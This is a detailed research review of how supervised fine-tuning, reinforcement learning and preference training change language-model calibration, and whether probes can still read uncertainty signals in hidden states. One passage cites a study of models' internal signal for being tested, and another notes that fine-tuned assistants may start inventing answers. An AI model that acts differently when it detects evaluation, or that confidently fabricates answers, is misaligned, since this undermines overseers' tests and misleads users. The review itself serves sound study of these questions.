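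Even a model that fits such a 60/40 split perfectly can end up nearly certain of X. With a β of 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used for DPO, a scaled margin of 0.405 multiplies the odds of X against Y by exp(0.405 / 0.05), or about 3,300. If the two started out equally probable, X now has a probability of 0.9997. When responses are long, the change is spread over many tokens, so the probability of a single answer letter may change much less. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* for a model favouring the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

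### Sharpening can be undone, collapse can't

Overconfidence is easy to correct if training has only multiplied the log-odds of every answer by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2.5. An answer with a probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, which become 1.01, so its probability rises to 0.73. An answer at 0.90 rises to 0.996. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 restores the original probabilities, and AUROC stays the same throughout.

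In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The trained model's probabilities looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them.

The penalty formula suggests why a single temperature can work well without being perfect. Suppose RL gives a calibrated model one point per right answer, with a penalty weight of 0.33. If the model puts a probability of 0.60 on one answer to a two-option question, the expected rewards of the two answers differ by 0.2, which adds 0.6 to the log-odds. At 0.90 they differ by 0.8, which adds 2.4. The probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.990, and a temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 0.60 and 0.86, against the original 0.60 and 0.90. In this idealised case, RL comes close to multiplying the log-odds by a constant, which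 a single temperature can undo.

Collapse is a different kind of damage. If training gives both answers a probability of 0.999, no rescaling can tell them apart again.

You can't tell from a rounded number which of the two has happened. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on BoolQ, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence that rounded to 1.000. Yet accuracy rose steadily across those nine groups, from 64.5% to 99.7%, so the digits beyond the third decimal place still ranked the answers well.

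### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie and colleagues gave this model three kinds of further training, each for 1,600 steps on the same data, with 5,000 examples per task. On four of the seven test tasks, the model picks a label, and its confidence is the label's normalised probability. On the other three (school maths, and trivia with and without supporting documents), it writes an answer and then judges it with a yes or no. The training data included such judgements of both right and wrong answers, so the model was trained on this self-judging step too.

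| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did best on every measure. The fall in ECE is less impressive than the rise in AUROC, because Xie and colleagues didn't compare SFT with a rescaled version of the starting model, which might have removed much of the same error with far less work. Rescaling couldn't have raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, because it doesn't change how answers are ranked by confidence. SFT improved that ranking, presumably in part because the model was trained on these seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. All the tests came from the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on others.

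The paper's table gives limited support to its abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability. Calibration error (ECE) fell under both, while AUROC stayed level under GRPO and fell only under DPO. The starting model had also already been through RL, so the experiment shows how more RL affects an already sharpened model, but can't show whether RL makes a calibrated model overconfident.

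Higher accuracy can explain at most part of the lower ECE after GRPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to accuracy, since a confidence near 1 is less wrong when more answers are right, but on trivia without documents, accuracy barely moved (54.2% to 54.4%) while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Confidence on this task is a yes-or-no judgement. GRPO gave one point for each correct judgement, so a model earns the most points by saying yes whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

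The groups sorted by confidence fit this well. Before training, average confidence jumped from 0.23 in a group with 24% accuracy to 0.98 in one with 34%. After GRPO, it jumped from 0.01 at 44% accuracy to 0.96 at 67%. Training moved the jump to around 50% accuracy, where the reward favours it, but confidence still did not rise gradually with accuracy.

DPO lost some of the ranking. On the maths problems its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and eight of the ten groups had nearly the same accuracy, between 93% and 95%. Adjusting the temperature can't restore the lost ranking. However, the rejected response in the maths and trivia pairs was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model only that answering is better than giving no answer. Pairs that contrast right solutions with wrong ones might do less harm, or even help.

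Sharpening also makes confidence thresholds less useful. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a trivia question was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence in between. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how many lookups to allow by setting the threshold. The lookups were also slightly better targeted. The SFT model gained 8.3 points of accuracy from looking up 19% of the questions, while the starting model gained 7.9 points from looking up 22%.

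### Why base models are often calibrated

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument that this loss favours calibration should apply to base models too. It isn't obvious that the argument extends to free-text answers, since the loss only scores individual tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when it does.

The study measures confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right.

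Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on questions where its main answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, until they total 0.6, would reduce the average loss on predicting whether the correct answer is among those wordings from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining optimizes for reductions of this kind, so miscalibration means that an easy one remains.

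Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The remaining question is whether adjusting confidence is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token, which requires an estimate of which answer it is likely to give. They prove that if such estimates are available, the adjustment takes only a small addition to the model, but they don't prove that training will find it.

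The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything, even if it can't identify the right one. This condition usually holds for a question about a capital city but often fails for a multi-step maths problem. The theory also covers only models trained with the likelihood loss, on questions like those in the training data. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RL or DPO.

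The results of more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families mostly matched these predictions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one Mistral 7B lineage, the base model and its SFT version were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

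Base models became underconfident when they reasoned in text before answering maths problems. On school maths, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. "Miscalibrated" can mean underconfident as well as overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition by training small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They used Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models whose answers the adapters could predict were also better calibrated. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one model family and one maths dataset.

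### When imitation makes calibration worse

The likelihood loss doesn't guarantee calibration. If each training question occurs once, with one answer, the training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 1. A model that memorises its examples therefore becomes overconfident on new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers usually stop pretraining before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while image classifiers often train well past that point and can end up badly overconfident.

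Instruction tuning, which is SFT on example instructions and responses, often makes several passes over a small dataset. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B this way and tested it on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally got worse with each pass over the data.

The harm to calibration depended on the data and the method. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, did the most harm. An equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers did less, and one pass over it improved calibration on the multiple-choice questions before further passes reversed the gain. With LoRA, calibration worsened only slightly as the passes increased, often by around 0.001 in ECE. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm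 because it covers a narrow range of topics and styles, since its 52,000 examples were generated from 175 written by people. They didn't vary diversity on its own, so this explanation is untested.

These results fit the theory reasonably well. A model trained on Alpaca learns its frequencies, which differ from those of Wikipedia or an exam, so there is no reason to expect the model to be calibrated on either.

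### Repairing a model after preference training

Often only the final, preference-trained model is available, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to fix that model's calibration. They fine-tuned four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the likelihood of the correct letter as the loss. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same datasets and, after the slash, on ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training.

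| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning had the lower error on the familiar datasets for all four models, by a clear margin for Llama and a narrow one for OLMo and Mistral. On ARC-Challenge, its error was much lower for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and higher for Vicuna. It also raised accuracy, by 1 to 4 points on the familiar datasets, and left the quality of the models' ordinary responses about the same.

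ECE normally covers only the probability of the option the model chose, but Xiao and colleagues also report a version that covers the probabilities of all the options. By that measure, temperature scaling had the lower error for every model on the familiar datasets. They don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers or only the scale. For someone who just needs the right scale on a known task, one fitted temperature seems a sensible first attempt.

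The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes Vicuna as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If Vicuna had no other post-training, its ECE of 0.142 is another case of overconfidence after SFT.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a loss that covers the question text as well as the answer. Llama's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 90%, but its ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.024 when the loss covered only the answer. Both are likelihood losses on the same data, so knowing that a model was trained with SFT isn't enough to predict how well calibrated it will be.

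A calibration term, added to reduce calibration error, groups the training questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and pulls the confidence towards that accuracy. At the recommended weight, the term achieved little. Llama's ECE stayed at 0.090 while its accuracy fell to 83%, and OLMo and Mistral behaved similarly. Vicuna's ECE did fall, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. Training on the calibration term alone gave almost perfect ECE but an accuracy of about 25%, the level expected from random guessing.

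They interpret this as a fundamental trade-off. In their framework, any model more accurate than the best model with zero calibration error must, by definition, have some calibration error. But this limit applies only to the probabilities that the model itself produces. Rescaling them afterwards can still bring ECE to zero without changing any answers, for example by setting the confidence of every answer to the model's average accuracy.

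Another approach is to prevent the damage during preference training. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration loss to DPO for each token. With c for the probability of the model's preferred token and z for an estimate of whether that token is correct, the added loss is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

This reduced ECE by 2.22% to 7.61% (presumably percentage points) on familiar data and by 1.46% to 10.44% on unfamiliar data, compared with plain DPO. Compared with the strongest alternative, it reduced ECE on familiar data by only 0.22% to 1.24%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.33%.

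However, the formula doesn't reward calibration. If z is 0.6, a calibrated c of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.48, while a c of 1 gives 0.40, so minimising the loss pushes c towards 1, much as RL does. Whenever z is below one half, it pushes c towards 0. I think the gains arise because the term mostly lowers confidence in tokens that disagree with the reference text, where DPO had raised it too far.

### Do post-trained models really have worse confidence?

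Two studies seem to contradict the view that RL and preference training harm calibration. In the first, Zhu and colleagues continued with RL after instruction tuning and found no significant further loss of calibration. But they started from a model whose calibration had already been damaged by three passes over Alpaca, and they used LoRA, which had limited the harm in their other experiments. The result shows that RL need not make a poorly calibrated model worse, but not how it affects a well-calibrated one.

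The second result is harder to reconcile. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The instruct versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC across model sizes, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities, by a number the model stated, or by the hedging in its wording, as scored by another model.

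Their token-based measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, not just the probability of the answer letter. The prompt asked for brief reasoning as well as an answer, so the mean includes the reasoning tokens. Suppose a response has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and an answer letter with a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.977, compared with 0.99 if the letter also had a probability of 0.99. The token that decides whether the answer is right hardly affects the result, so the measure mostly reflects how predictable the wording is.

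The prompt may also have favoured the instruct models. It required an answer, a confidence score and hedged language in a fixed format, and only instruct models are trained to follow such instructions. Tao and colleagues excluded responses that broke the format, so they may have compared the two versions on different questions. Higher accuracy would also lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stayed the same.

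| Study | Comparison | Confidence measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B before and after SFT, then RL | probability of the next token or answer letter | SFT mostly harmful, RL adds little |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | base and instruct models from several families | share of sampled answers with the same meaning | base models better when answering directly |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3 base and instruct | whole-response probability, stated number, hedging | instruct models better |

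Differences in the measure and the prompt could explain the conflict, but none of these studies tested that directly. A direct test would be to ask the same Qwen3 base and instruct models for a single letter and compare the letter probabilities. The advantage of instruct models in stated confidence and hedging is plausible regardless, because a base model has had little practice at describing its confidence on request.

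### Confidence before and after reasoning

For models that reason in text, the effect of training also depends on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same collection of maths problems. In SFT, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, while RL rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

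Their confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. Because it isn't a probability of being right, they evaluated how well it ranks, not its calibration. They tested whether the score, taken before the model had written anything, predicted which problems it would solve. They also sampled many finished solutions and checked whether a majority vote among the most confident 10% was more accurate than a vote among all of them.

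| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

RL had the worst score before reasoning but the most useful one afterwards. In the RL model, right and wrong solutions had almost the same confidence at first, but right ones had higher confidence once the model had committed to an approach. After distillation, wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones late in the reasoning. Using only the last 40% of each solution raised the RL model's result slightly further, to 63.3%.

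The RL model's AUROC of 0.320 is below chance because the model tended to be more confident before the problems it would fail. The score still contains information, since reversing it would give 0.680, the best of the four. Detecting the reversal requires graded answers, and three of the four test sets are small, so the exact figure may not replicate. A probe fitted to graded answers learns the right direction automatically, which temperature scaling can't do because it preserves the ranking.

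## Does post-training erase the internal signal or leave it unused?

There is little good evidence that post-training erases the internal signal. The paper that claims this most directly seems to have printed the wrong numbers in its table of probe results. Studies of related signals, such as whether a statement is true, mostly find that refitted probes do about as well after post-training as before. But post-training can make the model's answers reflect the same information much better or much worse.

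### The evidence for loss

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several of them with their backbones, the models they were trained from. They measured confidence on TriviaQA by how often ten sampled answers agreed. ECE rose from 0.114 in the backbone to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with RL alone, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which was trained with SFT alone. It fell slightly, from 0.146 to 0.120, in GLM-Z1-32B, which was trained with SFT followed by RL.

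Yao and colleagues asked whether the badly calibrated models had lost the information about correctness or only failed to express it. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and tested it on a random 20% of the questions.

| Training after the backbone | Reasoning model | Probe accuracy, backbone | Probe accuracy, reasoning model |
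|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| SFT only | DPSK-LLaMA-8B | 63.2% | 47.2% |

They conclude that RL alone and SFT alone destroy part of the uncertainty information, while SFT followed by RL strengthens it.

However, nine of these ten numbers exactly match the share of TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly, as reported in the paper's earlier tables. (The exception is MiMo's backbone, with 53.9% here and 45.4% earlier.) Even the accuracy of a probe that predicted "right" for every question would typically differ from the model's by around half a percentage point, because the pro​be would be tested on only a random fifth of some 18,000 questions. The nine matches therefore suggest that the table contains the models'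 accuracies by mistake, in which case it is not evidence about their hidden states.

The numbers would also be strange as probe results. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers 15.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "wrong" would be right 84.5% of the time, and a trained probe should not do far worse than that.

Even with the right numbers, this design would make it hard to show a loss of signal, because a probe's accuracy depends on how many of the model's answers are right. Always predicting the more common outcome gives an accuracy of 54.5% for DeepMath-Zero's backbone and 65.6% for DeepMath-Zero, so the two probes start from different baselines. AUROC would have avoided this problem. For Qwen3-32B, both columns describe the same weights, with reasoning off in one and on in the other, so training can't explain the difference between them.

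What a probe can detect also depends on its position. A backbone that answers immediately has done much of the relevant computation by the end of the question, but a reasoning model may write hundreds more tokens and change its answer. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% involved getting stuck in flawed reasoning and 4.3% had a final answer that didn't match the reasoning. A probe at the end of the question could easily miss these failures, even if the hidden states after the reasoning contained a good signal.

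In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed their probe later. They split the reasoning into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, and read the hidden state at the last token of each chunk. One of their models was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Yao and colleagues call DPSK-LLaMA-8B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. Its accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 percentage points lower when it read the hidden state 10% of the way through a chunk.

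So SFT on reasoning left this model with a usable signal, at least for maths. The training may have strengthened the signal, since the same method worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes short solutions. But the distilled model wasn't trained from the Instruct model, and long solutions give a probe more visible clues, such as a second check that reaches the same result. Zhang and colleagues also found that stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the model had often kept going after its hidden states indicated a correct answer.

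### Old probes for truth often still work

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a probe built before post-training still works afterwards. Their probe detects whether a statement in the prompt is true, for example "The city of New York is in the United States". Its direction is the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones.

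For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for this direction was fitted on five sets of statements and tested on the sixth, with each set held out in turn. The base model's probe was also tested on an SFT version and the final Instruct version, and compared with probes refitted on those models. It was more accurate in eight of the twelve comparisons, and its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below the refitted probe's to 3.8 points above.

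Du and colleagues also added the direction to the hidden states or subtracted it, to push the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE or back. The base model's direction had nearly the same effect on the post-trained models as their own directions did. A direction for refusing requests did not transfer as well. The Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all the harmless prompts, but the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

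One weakness is that the probe may partly detect which word the model is about to write, rather than a separate assessment of truth. Their prompt contains four solved examples, and the probe reads the prompt's last token, just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE.

Du and colleagues also asked whether "entropy neurons", which scale the logits up or down much as a temperature does, caused the changes in output confidence. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so they rule out this explanation. I'm less sure, because neurons with the same weights can still activate to different degrees.

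*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar result with refitted probes. Its truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base models, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters and for every number of training labels tested.

### Judgements that ignore available information

Laubrock compared probes and answers in more detail, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The study measures judgements about a text in the prompt, such as whether a human or an AI wrote it and whether a statement is true, rather than a model's uncertainty about its own answers.

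Laubrock took the log-odds of the two possible answer words for each text and computed d′ from their AUROC. Rescaling can't improve d′, so this is a fairer test than comparing a probe with the model's yes-or-no answers.

On authorship, the d′ of the models' answers was mostly near zero or negative, while the probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short German chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with declines in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type. The average decline was 0.29 when two other prompt wordings were included, but individual results varied a lot with the wording. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the unused information was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style.

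Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table shows d′ before and after post-training for these statements and for statements about diverse facts. The highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Negated, probe | Negated, answers | Facts, probe | Facts, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 |
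| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |

(The Gemma base models gave the two answer words only 18% to 32% of their probability, so their results are less reliable.)

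The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus therefore had an internal signal for the truth of negated statements that their answers did not use, and SFT led the answers to use it. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on simple statements to the negated statements in these two base models, it tended to score false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. The probe apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not", which may explain what had gone wrong in the answers. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

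The columns on diverse facts are more relevant to confidence, because judging these statements requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt. The gap between probe and answers was modest, and post-training changed it little. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.52 before post-training and 0.34 after. In the final OLMo 2, the remaining gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93 for the probe and 0.90 for the answers. Laubrock's explanation is that these judgements depend mainly on whether the model has learned the fact, and the answers already reflected most of what it had learned.

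We can infer from these results that post-training can change how well a model's answers use a piece of information without much changing how well a probe reads it. We can't infer how often this happens to the signal for the model's own errors. That signal is different because training changes which of the model's answers are right, and so changes what a correctness probe has to predict, whereas it doesn't change whether a human wrote a text.

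### Where in the model the change happens

Laubrock used two techniques to find which part of the model produces the different answers. Both combine a base model with its SFT version. This is possible because SFT starts from the base model's weights and leaves the hidden states similar enough for either version to process.

Model stitching combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. For example, a hybrid of the 32-layer Apertus could take its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT version. If this hybrid answers like the base model, the weights responsible for the difference between the two versions are in the first 8 layers.

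On the textbook summaries, SFT lowered the d′ of Apertus's authorship answers from 0.43 to −0.04. Replacing the first 8 layers of the SFT model with those of the base model raised it to 0.59, and the reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.50. If SFT had only changed how the model turns a finished judgement into an answer word, the result should have followed the upper layers, but it followed the first 8. However, both hybrids fall outside the range of the two original models, so mixing their layers has effects of its own and the sizes of these changes aren't reliable.

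Activation patching shows where in the prompt the versions differ. Researchers run version A on a prompt and save its hidden states after a certain layer. They then run version B on the same prompt, but replace its hidden states at chosen tokens with the saved ones. If B now answers like A, the difference between them was present in those tokens' hidden states at that layer.

In Laubrock's authorship prompt, the text comes first, followed by the question and a cue for the answer. At layer 16, replacing the SFT version of Apertus's hidden states for the text with the base model's barely changed d′ (from −0.04 to −0.11). Replacing those for the tokens after the text raised d′ to 0.41, about the base model's level. So halfway through the network, the two versions had interchangeable representations of the text but differed in what information from it was present at the later tokens.

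SFT also changes the representation of the text itself. In the lower layers of Apertus, the hidden states of the text carried part of the difference. Two models can, however, improve on the same judgement in different ways. For negated statements in OLMo 2, transferring only the SFT version's hidden states for the statement to the base model produced 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so the base model's upper layers could use the new representation without any training. In Apertus, the same transfer never produced more than 23%, while transferring the hidden states after the statement produced 96% at layer 10.

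Laubrock also compared old and refitted probes at two places in the authorship prompt. At the tokens of the text, old probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. Refitted probes recovered much of this, but in four of the six model families they still did worse than probes on the base model for at least one type of text. In Gemma 3 4B, refitted probes lost 0.90 d′ on the textbook summaries.

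By the definitions used here, the signal was intact at the text tokens, but at the answer position it had moved and was partly lost. People who probe for correctness often read at or near the answer, so they should try earlier tokens before concluding that a signal has disappeared.

The losses at the last token seem to conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, whose old probes worked well there. Du and colleagues gave the model solved examples and chose the layer where their tracing found the strongest encoding of truth. Laubrock gave no examples in this test and found that the losses grew with depth. These differences could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested that.

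### Two thousand labelled examples

Post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship, possibly because it taught the model to judge truth but not authorship. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text.

To test whether a few labels are enough, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs, the data also contained 1,994 authorship judgements about German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

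| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Refitted probes at the answer position did about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the base model. On the newspaper segments, for example, their d′ was between 2.93 and 3.14, compared with 3.14 for the base model. Training on correct labels therefore seems to have made the models' answers reflect information that was already present in the base model.

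Training with correct labels made the models' answers on the chats worse than guessing. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human news don't distinguish chats in the same way, and a probe trained on news in the base model ranked the chats in reverse (d′ of −0.44). Across the 300 chats, this probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained with correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained with random labels.

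This is a concern when training a model's confidence on one kind of question. The training may connect the output to a cue that works for those questions but fails on others, even if probes fitted separately to each kind of question show no damage.

The study doesn't explain the original decline, though. The official SFT, on about 940,000 conversations, had lowered the answers, but fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone left them close to those of the base model.

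### Remembering what the prompt says

Ravulapalli and Chadha study a simpler kind of information. Their prompts assign tasks to several names, add distracting text, and end with a question about one name's task. They train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the right task. This allows a comparison between what a probe can read and what the model outputs, though the information again isn't uncertainty about an answer.

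In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the model's failures from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and raised the accuracy of refitted probes from 0.787 to 0.953. DPO and RL then changed little, with 49 and 48 failures. At least for this task, SFT made the information easier to read.

The other result comes from a version of OLMo 3 7B that its developers trained with RL on programming tasks, without SFT first. Over 2,400 training steps, its recall with ten names in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while refitted probes showed no clear trend. It looks as if the model kept the signal but stopped using it. But the fall is only about two standard errors, if the 300 trials per checkpoint were independent.

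When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the output may still contain the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an older open model, by training one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 candidate answers. On the 193 test trials that the fully pretrained model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier found the right answer 14.0% of the time and the logit classifier 18.1%. Their log losses were nearly equal. Each classifier was trained on only 20 examples per class, so better classifiers might still find a difference.

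They report something similar for six models that had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When the model was wrong, probes recovered the right value far more often than chance, but they never beat the model's logits.

### Why a flat probe score doesn't prove preservation

It is tempting to take an unchanged probe score as proof that training preserved the signal, but there are several reasons not to.

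The programming run had only five usable checkpoints, which may be too few to detect a loss. With five points, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the scores rise at every step or fall at every step. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's other analysis of RL on programming, described earlier, the accuracy of refitted probes did fall.

A probe's score can also stay at its maximum while the signal weakens. Probes on negated statements scored at or near the maximum in all of Laubrock's models. If the hidden states of true and false statements were ten standard deviations apart, training could halve that distance and the probe would still get the maximum score. Many of the probes at the text positions had the same problem, so the short chats, where scores were lower, are the more informative test.

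Correctness probes partly measure how difficult a question is, so training could also remove information about particular answers without lowering the overall AUROC. Detecting this would require testing how well the probe separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Even if post-training fully preserves the information, the model may start to use it differently. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined how models check claims from posters with different jobs. In the deep layers of the base model, the direction for the job's status pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (cosine −0.24). After SFT this opposition was gone, and the effect of the job on the model's judgement had reversed. This change could not be seen in the probes' accuracy at identifying the poster's job, which was about 1.00 at every stage of training.

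Better probe scores also don't mean that the model's output reflects more of the signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal signal for whether a model is being tested, in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training made this signal easier to read, but its correlation with what the models wrote about being tested stayed weak, at most 0.05 in the base models and 0.15 in the final ones.

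In the same study, probes fitted after SFT, after DPO and to the final model had almost identical directions, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's probe direction differed from these, with a cosine of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. If correctness signals behave the same way, a probe fitted after SFT should still work much better after the later stages than one fitted to the base model.

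Finally, most of these comparisons involve a single training run, and a second run with the same data might turn out differently. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation in Qwen3-1.7B. For each version of the model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together, and they defined the distance between two versions as the share of links that appear in only one of the two lists. A short SFT run with LoRA moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, while two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

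The effect of SFT was clearly larger than the variation between training runs. DPO's effect was about as large as the difference between two DPO runs, and Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of a light RL run from such variation. They stress that this doesn't show that RL had no effect. Their measure doesn't concern correctness, so it doesn't show how much a correctness probe would vary between runs. Still, the results suggest that researchers would need repeated training runs before attributing small changes after DPO or RL, in either direction, to the method.

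## When does fine-tuning on new tasks or facts weaken a model's sense of what it does not know?

People often fine-tune a finished model on a task or new facts without thinking about calibration. This can make the model overconfident. An assistant that used to decline questions it couldn't answer may start inventing answers. Most studies of the problem look only at outputs. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), the most direct test of the hidden states, found that new probes could still read the uncertainty signal after fine-tuning.

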